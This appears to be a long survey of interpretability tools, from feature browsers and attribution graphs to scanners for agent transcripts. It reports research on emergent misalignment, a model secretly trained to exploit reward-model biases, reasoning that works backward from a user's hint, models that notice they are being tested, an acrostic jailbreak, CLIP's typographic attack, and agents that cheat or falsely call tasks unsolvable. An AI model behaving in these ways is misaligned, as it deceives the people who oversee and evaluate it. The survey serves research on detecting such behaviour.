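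When Neuronpedia's developers made pages for a small model that writes Python code, they had to choose between datasets. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary Python files gave uninterpretable top examples because the files contained words the model had not learned. Removing or replacing those words made the examples easier to interpret. The change was sensible, but a dataset that makes features look clearer doesn't always make their labels more accurate. The pages also needed two lists of examples because the model's neurons use negative activations too. One neuron has its highest activations on the keyword "for" and its lowest on the function "sorted", and an ordinary page would have left out the "sorted" examples.

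### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

OpenAI released an early feature browser, Microscope, in 2020. It had a page for every neuron in the main layers of eight image models. Each page showed a feature visualization and often the photographs that activated the neuron most. A series of articles on circuits in the online journal *Distill* linked its pictures of neurons to these pages, so readers could check an interpretation against examples the authors had not selected for the article.

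Anthropic later built similar pages, which it called dashboards, for the features of sparse autoencoders. As Lin and Bloom recount, Callum McDougall reproduced them in a program called SAE Vis, which Neuronpedia then used. Neuronpedia had started as a site where people wrote explanations of neurons, but its developers changed direction when autoencoders became popular. In November 2026 they returned to neurons and added pages for 8.6 million of them in nine models.

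### The word "iPod" on an apple

CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Goh and colleagues examined its neurons using feature visualizations and the images that most activated each one. They found many that each responded to one concept in different forms, which they called multimodal neurons. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

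If a written word activates the same neurons as the object it names, then putting the word on a different object might change how CLIP classifies that object. Goh and colleagues put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. They also added words to photographs from a standard dataset, which often changed the classification.

By their account, they got the idea for the attack from the neurons, although researchers already knew that CLIP could read some text in images. The photographs confirmed that the attack worked, without relying on the display. A plain folder of each neuron's top images would probably have been enough to suggest the idea, because the most important clue was that pictures of words appeared among pictures of objects. Someone who knew that CLIP could read might also have just tried a label. Other researchers acted on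 the finding. For example, Materzynska, Torralba and Bau (2022) developed a way to separate CLIP's response to written words from its response to objects, which made the attack less effective.

Researchers identified these ordinary neurons by looking at examples for many neurons, without using a learned dictionary. Microscope made this practice easier for people outside OpenAI.

### Bible verses and 9.11

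In 2024, many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 was bigger. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigated this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an interface called Monitor.

For Monitor, Transluce first used a language model to describe each of the network's roughly 459,000 neurons. When a user selects part of a response, Monitor finds the neurons that were most active or had the most influence on it, and a language model groups those with related descriptions. Users can then strengthen or switch off a group to see what changes. They can start from a behavior and don't need to know which page to open, as they would in a conventional browser.

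When the model wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, the groups included neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. Both could explain the mistake, since September 11 is later than September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce switched off the neurons for Bible verses, the model answered correctly and became more accurate on similar comparisons.

Monitor did well at turning up a hypothesis that researchers lacked. People had already suggested that models might be confusing decimals with dates or software versions, but Bible verses were a more surprising idea. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons confirms that they contribute to the mistake. It is weaker evidence that their link to the Bible is the reason, because single neurons tend to respond to many concepts. The same neurons might also respond to section numbers in legal documents, for example,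 and switching them off would affect both.

A spreadsheet of neuron descriptions, sorted by influence on the answer, would have contained the same clue. Grouping the descriptions made the pattern easier to see, but a script could have done that without an interface. The descriptions and the calculation of influence therefore contributed most to the finding. Transluce presented the case as a demonstration of Monitor's capabilities and did not repair the model.

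### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original model and the misaligned versions on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much higher their average activation was in the misaligned versions. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned responses without making more than 10% of responses incoherent.

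They interpreted the features only after these steps, by reading top-activating examples and automatic labels. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Several others responded to sarcasm. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the misaligned models.

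Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Further training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and these characters behave badly in other ways too.

The feature may also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation increased substantially when only 5% of the new training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

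The researchers knew about the misbehavior before they started, but they say the autoencoder immediately gave them hypotheses about its cause and let them progress faster than with simpler methods. When they trained a reasoning model to give bad answers, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Someone who read those transcripts could have guessed that personas were involved without using an autoencoder, but would not have learned which directions to steer or monitor.

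The dictionary provided the ranking and the directions for steering, and neither required a browser. Researchers named the features by reading examples and labels. In most studies it is hard to tell how much this reading contributed, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a comparison that helps to isolate its contribution.

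They made four open models misaligned and listed the 200 features in each whose activation had increased the most and the 200 whose activation had decreased the most. They took labels from Neuronpedia where it had them and generated the rest with GPT-5-mini. They then read the labels and chose about 30 features per model that seemed relevant, such as ones for jailbreaks, manipulation or refusals. An account with the same name as the one that hosts their code requested the two more specific labels on the "how to" page.

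Steering with about 20% of these candidates caused misalignment. The most effective, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned responses 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

For comparison, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same lists. The random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, while the features they had chosen produced 2.2% to 4.6%. A feature's rank on the list did not predict its effect, so the labels must have added useful information. The comparison slightly favors the chosen features, because the researchers tried more steering strengths on promising ones. It also tests only the labels, which would have been just as useful in a table of 200 as on the feature pages.

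They next searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training a model on these documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A feature's top examples are therefore not necessarily the text that would teach a model the corresponding behavior.

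Others have tested the original finding in open models and investigated where the features come from. The early warning is still a proposal. Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehavior to look for and had prompts that reliably produced it.

### Putting activations into words

Reading examples takes time, and a dictionary can describe an activation only with the features it contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

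A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector *h* and writes a short text *z*. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2$$

Here *R* is the reconstructor. The pairs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be from always guessing the average activation.

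This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent gibberish, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Anthropic's Claude, then penalize large departures from that style.

The method's most convincing success came during safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

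The researchers did not have this hypothesis beforehand, and the training data confirmed it independently. The hypothesis also gave the developers a specific fault to repair. The researchers did not test the simpler method of searching for training examples whose prompt and answer were in different languages. That search would have found the fault quickly, although someone would first have had to think of it.

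Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. This method flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned its suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the rate, as the researchers had predicted. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

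The main weakness is that the verbalizer produces false statements. For example, it may refer to a specific book when the text is only about the same period of history. Among statements about the input, general themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur across several tokens are more reliable than those that appear at only one. People can check these statements by reading the input, but statements about the model's thinking are much harder to verify. The verbalizer might also make inferences from an activation and describe something the original model never represented.

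It is also slow. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of explanation, so explaining every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens describes an activation with a ranked list of single tokens. It extends the calculation behind the promoted tokens on a feature page, which ignores the later layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate the average effect of those layers with a matrix for each layer ℓ:

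$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how much a small change in the activation at position *t* would change the final layer at the same position or a later one, *t′*. Averaging the derivatives over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives a matrix. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual output calculation gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. High scores indicate tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it doesn't say them in this case.

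Averaging over many prompts matters because a single prompt would mix the general tendency to say a word with how the model uses it in that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, omits the matrix and applies the output calculation directly, which usually gives unreadable results in earlier layers.

Gurnee and colleagues explore the results in an interactive table with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer. Users can pin a word to see where it ranks highly. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The table contained "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, as well as words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

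In other cases, the lens showed that a model had noticed a bug in some code or recognized search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In safety tests, it revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations of these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before. This suggests that good results on a test can depend on the model recognizing the test.

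The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. As with the other methods, most of the information comes from the calculation rather than the display. A researcher could print the same words as a list, but the table makes it easier to notice that a word persists across many positions or appears in only a few layers.

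### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

Much of the criticism of sparse autoencoders concerns tasks where the researcher can name the concept in advance. *AxBench* (2025) found that prompting a model steered it better than autoencoders did. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give autoencoders lower priority, after finding them worse than a simple classifier at detecting harmful requests. Other critics have found that autoencoders produce plausible features even from networks with random weights.

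Newer results also cast doubt on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, the purpose for which Peng and colleagues had defended them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents find the underlying cause. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the concept that connected them. Natural language autoencoders helped even when the agents had no access to the training data. This may be partly because they start as copies of the model under investigation, which already contained the relevant knowledge.

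The persona features are the best argument for autoencoders. Researchers used an autoencoder to find directions that control a serious misbehavior, and the approach worked again in four other models. Autoencoders also leave less room for fabrication than a verbalizer does, because anyone can repeat the simple calculation that produces each feature's activation. They need less compute, so researchers can run them on far more text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used autoencoder features to check what their verbalizer wrote.

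Researchers still work with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind released a new set for Gemma 3 after its announcement, and Neuronpedia now hosts sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Some Neuronpedia feature pages also let users label a feature with a natural language autoencoder and compare its description with the examples on the same page.

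## Browsers for circuits

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced each other and the next token when a language model processed one prompt. Unlike a feature page, it shows what activated a feature on that prompt and what the feature affected next. A circuit browser is software for exploring, labeling and testing these graphs.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs and an interface for exploring them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used both to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

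### Replacing part of the network

A language model's attention layers move information between tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token. Because a diagram of MLP neurons would be hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder's features can therefore replace the layer's neurons.

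They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where *a* lists the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ′, and the matrix *W* converts them into a contribution to layer ℓ. This design shortens the graphs. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but it may leave out steps that the original model performs.

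Transcoders imitate MLP layers imperfectly. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers at once in a smaller research model with 18 layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts.

To study one prompt, they correct the replacement in two ways. They add whatever the transcoder missed as a fixed quantity, which appears in the graph as error nodes. They also hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their values from that prompt. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections force this match, so it is not evidence that both produce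 the output in the same way.

With these quantities fixed, the direct effects between features are linear. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times a weight, and the target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them has a value of 6. A "state" feature adds 2 and an error node subtracts 1, which gives a total of 7. If the "Texas" feature's threshold is 5, it becomes active. Without "Dallas" the total would be only 1, so a reader can predict from the graph that switching off "Dallas" would switch off "Texas".

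The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace a path back past one.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The software removes most of them by estimating each node's influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge, then scales the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

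$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In a made-up graph, the output "Austin" gets 0.5 of its input from a "say Austin" feature, 0.3 from "Texas" and 0.1 from each of two minor features. "Say Austin" gets 0.4 of its input from "Texas", 0.4 from "capital" and 0.2 from a third minor feature. The influence of "Texas" is 0.3 directly plus 0.5 × 0.4 through "say Austin", or 0.5 in total. "Capital" has no direct edge to the output but has an influence of 0.2 through "say Austin". If we ignore the prompt's tokens, the influences add up to 1.5. "Say Austin", "Texas" and "capital" account for 1.2, or 80%, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps these three and removes the minor features.

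*circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making the graphs, has default thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, and limits a graph to 7,500 features. Ameisen and colleagues used about the same thresholds, which typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. They call their choice arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph small enough to interpret.

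The choice makes a large difference. They pruned the graph for a prompt about a fictional acronym at four node thresholds and measured completeness, which is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining graph explains:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

### From Dallas to Austin

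Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have identified the state first or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the study on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, and their account shows how much a person has to decide.

The user first chooses a prompt and the outputs to explain. By default, the program traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. The user can then change how much of the graph to prune. On Neuronpedia, Hanna and colleagues share a graph of the Dallas prompt with a pruning threshold of 0.6, which is stricter than the default.

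Next, the user chooses which nodes to pin to a smaller diagram and how to label their features. Hanna and colleagues pinned 26.

The user then decides which nodes to group together. Hanna and colleagues put 19 of their nodes into five groups, including a "Texas" group of six features. Grouping ignores differences that seem irrelevant to the prompt. One of the Texas features in Haiku, for example, responds to law and government in the state. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt about Michael Jordan, their "Michael Jordan" group even included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried several ways to automate grouping, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

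The resulting diagram has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "Austin". To test this path, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found its "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their original value, intervening only in layers 16 to 21. For a slightly reworded prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

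Lindsey and colleagues had obtained the same change in Haiku. When they swapped in features for places that are not US states, they sometimes needed larger activations. They also found direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step path. Users can run similar tests on Neuronpedia without writing code. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), suppressing the "Texas" group made Gemma output "Albany", the capital of New York, while suppressing "capital" made it output "Texas".

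Ameisen and colleagues explain that if researchers suppress one feature while keeping attention fixed, the features it directly feeds will almost certainly change as the graph predicts, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Later effects can differ from the prediction, so the change to "Sacramento" is much better evidence for the graph than a drop in the activation of "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas".

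### Planning ahead in rhymed verse

The Dallas prompt is mainly a demonstration, since the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. In their study of poetry, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before features for rhyme and meaning combined to select "rabbit", but they found a different mechanism.

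The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line began. Another graph, for the word "like", showed that the "rabbit" features also promoted comparisons, which would help the line end naturally with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues call this planning because the model represents several possible endings in advance, and these representations influence the words leading up to the ending.

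When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features while adding a "green" feature at different tokens, which changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. One line listed as a success ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the 70% figure may be slightly too high.

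This case does well on the first two of the four questions. The researchers report that they did not start with the hypothesis, and the changes in the poems confirmed it independently of the diagram. However, they did not register their expectations in advance. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan.

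A simpler display might have worked. A list of the features with the most influence on "rabbit", with the token where each was active, would have included the same candidates at the line break. Someone who already suspected planning could also have trained a classifier to predict the last word from the activations at the line break. The calculation that traced influence backward was probably more important than the drawing. Lindsey and colleagues partly disagree. They say the raw graphs were not very useful on their own and that an interactive interface was essential, but they don't report trying a sorted list.

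Other researchers have followed up on the finding. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares planning in several language models and describes circuits similar to those in Haiku. This research does not itself change how anyone trains or monitors a model.

### When written reasoning differs from the computation

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and safety researchers want to monitor it for signs of bad intentions. Earlier experiments showed that this reasoning can be misleading. For example, models given a biased hint often wrote a justification for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

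Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot reliably calculate unaided, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In their graph of the response, this number came from features for the suggested 4 and for division by 5, so the model had worked backward from the hint. Suppressing these features moved its value for the cosine away from 0.8.

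In a comparison case, the graph indicated that Haiku really calculated the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64. The researchers then changed the suggested answer in both prompts. Haiku's cosine reasoning always ended at the new suggestion, while its square root answer stayed correct.

This is a weaker example of discovery than the poem. The researchers say they had a clear guess about what they would find, and changing the hint would have shown, without a graph, that the answer depended on it. The graph also showed the intermediate step, division by 5, but not why the model used the hint. The researchers present the case as a proof of concept, not a check already in use.

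Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic also didn't match its computation. It added 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that determined its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the 1, as people learn at school. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would give, so the 98 does not necessarily mean that the model had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9.

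Nikankin and colleagues had already described addition in language models as a collection of rough rules, so the main idea was not new. Addition was still a useful check on how people label nodes, because Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found they had made many mistakes when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They could not check features for topics such as refusal this thoroughly.

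### A hidden goal and a late refusal

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, so the model tended to add one.

The main feature for these biases was active in all 100 chat prompts the researchers tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the chat formatting. This surprised them because they had expected the bias features to be active when a bias was relevant. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, it reduced the share of answers that mentioned calling the police from 42% to 6%.

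The activation counts were the best evidence that the features were almost always active, and these counts would fit in a small table. The graphs were more useful for showing which habits depended on the features. The model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes, for example, came mostly from other features, apparently because training had reinforced the habit directly.

In one attack, researchers hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked Haiku to assemble it and explain how to make one. Haiku began to comply, then refused. A graph showed separate features contributing the letters without combining into the concept, suggesting that Haiku had not understood the hidden word before writing it. Another graph suggested that the start of a new sentence helped trigger the refusal. To test this without manipulating any features, the researchers asked the model not to use punctuation,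 and the attack became somewhat more effective.

This example does well on the second question because the test used only an ordinary prompt. However, someone reading a few transcripts might also have noticed that refusals came at the start of a new sentence. The graphs did not show how the end of a sentence triggered the refusal, because the effect depended on changes in attention.

### What outside users found

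Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release of *circuit-tracer* on May 29, 2025, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). They could also upload graphs made in other programs, using a shared format.

In August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, the organization behind Neuronpedia, published a review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote its introduction. By then users had made more than 7,000 graphs, and several groups had written their own software and reproduced many of the original findings. Most of this work used small models. The review describes sensible graphs that showed both expected and unexpected mechanisms, but says the behaviors were often less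 exciting than those in Haiku.

Hanna and colleagues reproduced a result about languages. Given a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, Gemma had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the Spanish features, the model continued in English.

The new work also revealed problems with the graphs. Other researchers had presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but graphs of addition instead showed features for particular pairs of numbers. According to the review, training a transcoder preserves information but not necessarily its geometry, so a graph can misrepresent how a model organizes numbers even when its output is correct.

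Improving the replacement model did not always improve the graphs. In one experiment with GPT-2, further training reduced a measure of the difference between the replacement's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of influence that the graphs could trace back to the prompt fell slightly, from 72.3% to 70.5%.

Each graph covers only one prompt. The review compares it to a record of a program's execution, because it shows how a model added two particular numbers but not how the model adds in general. Combining graphs would help, but Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was still no known way to do this, and that labeling and grouping were still highly manual. They also wrote that nobody had systematically used circuits to study safety problems such as misleading reasoning, refusals and jailbreaks. The best-known safety results were still individual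 cases.

### Adding attention

Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they do not explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a short text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", so the model only had to repeat the name. The graph showed that "Sally" had appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph likewise did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues say this problem made many graphs essentially useless.

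The research group OpenMOSS has extended the method to attention. Neuronpedia began supporting the group's graphs in April 2026 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Lin and colleagues explain that triangular nodes represent features of the attention layers, and that selecting one lists the pairs of features that caused it to attend from one token to another. The "Aunt Sally" graph lacked this kind of information.

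*HeadVis* addresses the same gap with a browser for attention heads, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compare to the feature pages that researchers already use. Anthropic's published code, *headvis*, shows the texts that most activate each head, the head's attention patterns, and measures such as how strongly it continues repeated sequences. Users can also break down a link between two tokens into pairs of features. By June 2026, Neuronpedia had pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). These pages help researchers understand what a head does in general, whereas an attribution graph concerns one prompt.

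OpenAI instead trained a model whose circuits should be easier to understand from the start. Most of the weights between units are zero in this weight-sparse transformer, the Python-writing model for which Neuronpedia made special pages. Lin and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a viewer that shows an MLP neuron, the channels it reads from and writes to, and the other neurons connected to those channels. Because the viewer displays the model's own weights, it needs no transcoder and has no error nodes. But it covers only the MLP layers, and Lin and colleagues warn that the work has not been fully validated. It also doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

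### How often the graphs are right

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph explains only part of the computation. In one example from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues tried an obscured request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the obscured words were error nodes, so they could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

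The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional "Michael Batkin".

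Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore look different even when the model uses much the same mechanism, which makes it harder to generalize from either.

Analyzing a graph also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with further time needed for testing. That is fast for a research project but far too slow for checking every answer a model gives. They also caution that if a safety audit with these tools found nothing wrong, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily miss a problem.

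Defenders can reply that the graphs only supply hypotheses, which researchers then test with interventions. This is a good defense of individual findings. Intervening on the "rabbit" features changed entire lines of verse, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

Validation experiments are less reassuring about graphs in general, because researchers mostly test graphs that already make sense. Lindsey and colleagues write that they attempted their validation experiments only after choosing the cases that interested them. They also had to choose how strongly to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm an appealing explanation.

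Ameisen and colleagues ran one broader test, removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, whether or not it was part of a clear explanation. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This suggests that the graphs contain real information about the model, but the test covered only effects within the model, not whether people had labeled and grouped the features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues also found that predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

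A better test of the whole method would use randomly chosen prompts. People would label and group every graph and record their predictions before any intervention. The share of correct predictions would then cover all the prompts, including the three-quarters that don't produce a satisfying graph.

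## Viewers and search tools for agent transcripts

An attribution graph shows how a model chose one token, but a single run of an AI agent can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Transluce points out. Researchers who want to find out what an agent did usually start with its transcript. Viewers display transcripts one at a time, and search tools look for a particular behavior across many of them.

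At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 15 hours to read a transcript of 300,000 tokens, and one benchmark can produce hundreds of transcripts. An average pass rate is much quicker to read, but *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that it can hide important details.

Reading a small sample of transcripts can easily miss rare behavior. If 2% of transcripts contain the behavior, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no examples. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models to help its staff search for cheating across many benchmarks and models because reading every transcript by hand was infeasible, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

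### Scanners in Inspect Scout

Inspect is AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. Its log viewer lists the attempts with their scores and opens each one as a sequence of messages and tool calls. This is enough for someone who already knows which attempt to read. Inspect Scout, which AISI built with Meridian Labs, helps evaluators decide which of thousands of attempts to read.

Scout does this with scanners, which are functions that take part of a transcript and return a result such as a category or a count. Some scanners only match text. One example, which Dubois and colleagues published with their guide, searches tool results for "command not found" and lists the programs the agent tried to use. Other scanners give a language model the transcript and a question. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions ready-made scanners for refusals and signs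 of evaluation awareness.

A scanner can be very short. An example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation checks for reward hacking with a single yes-or-no question, with a warning that this is not a good prompt. Evaluators can also run a scanner during an evaluation, so its result appears alongside the ordinary score.

Dubois and colleagues built a more careful scanner after their keyword search found only a few of the refusals in a set of security challenges. They defined four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal to attempt the task. When they tried the scanner on small batches of transcripts, the language model sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt.

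Dubois and colleagues then checked the scanner against 400 samples that a researcher had labeled by hand. It chose the same category as the researcher 99.0% of the time. Refusals are fairly objective, so this accuracy may not carry over to subtler behavior. During the check, they also found agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable or that their environment was broken. They added such cases to the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same validation set. This second test is weaker because the set had already influenced the definition.

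### One question's path through Docent

In Transluce's Docent, the user asks a question about a set of agent transcripts in ordinary language. A language model reads every transcript and describes anything that matches, and the user can open the passage behind each observation. For a more precise measurement, the question becomes a rubric that defines the behavior and what counts as evidence of it.

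Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, used Docent to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-4o failed some of its attempts at InterCode, a benchmark of beginner-level security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o had attempted each of 79 tasks five times and succeeded in 68.6% of the attempts.

They first used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck. Docent wrote short descriptions of the relevant events in each transcript. A large language model proposed categories for these descriptions, and a smaller one assigned each description to a category. Docent then adjusted the categories to reduce overlaps and gaps.

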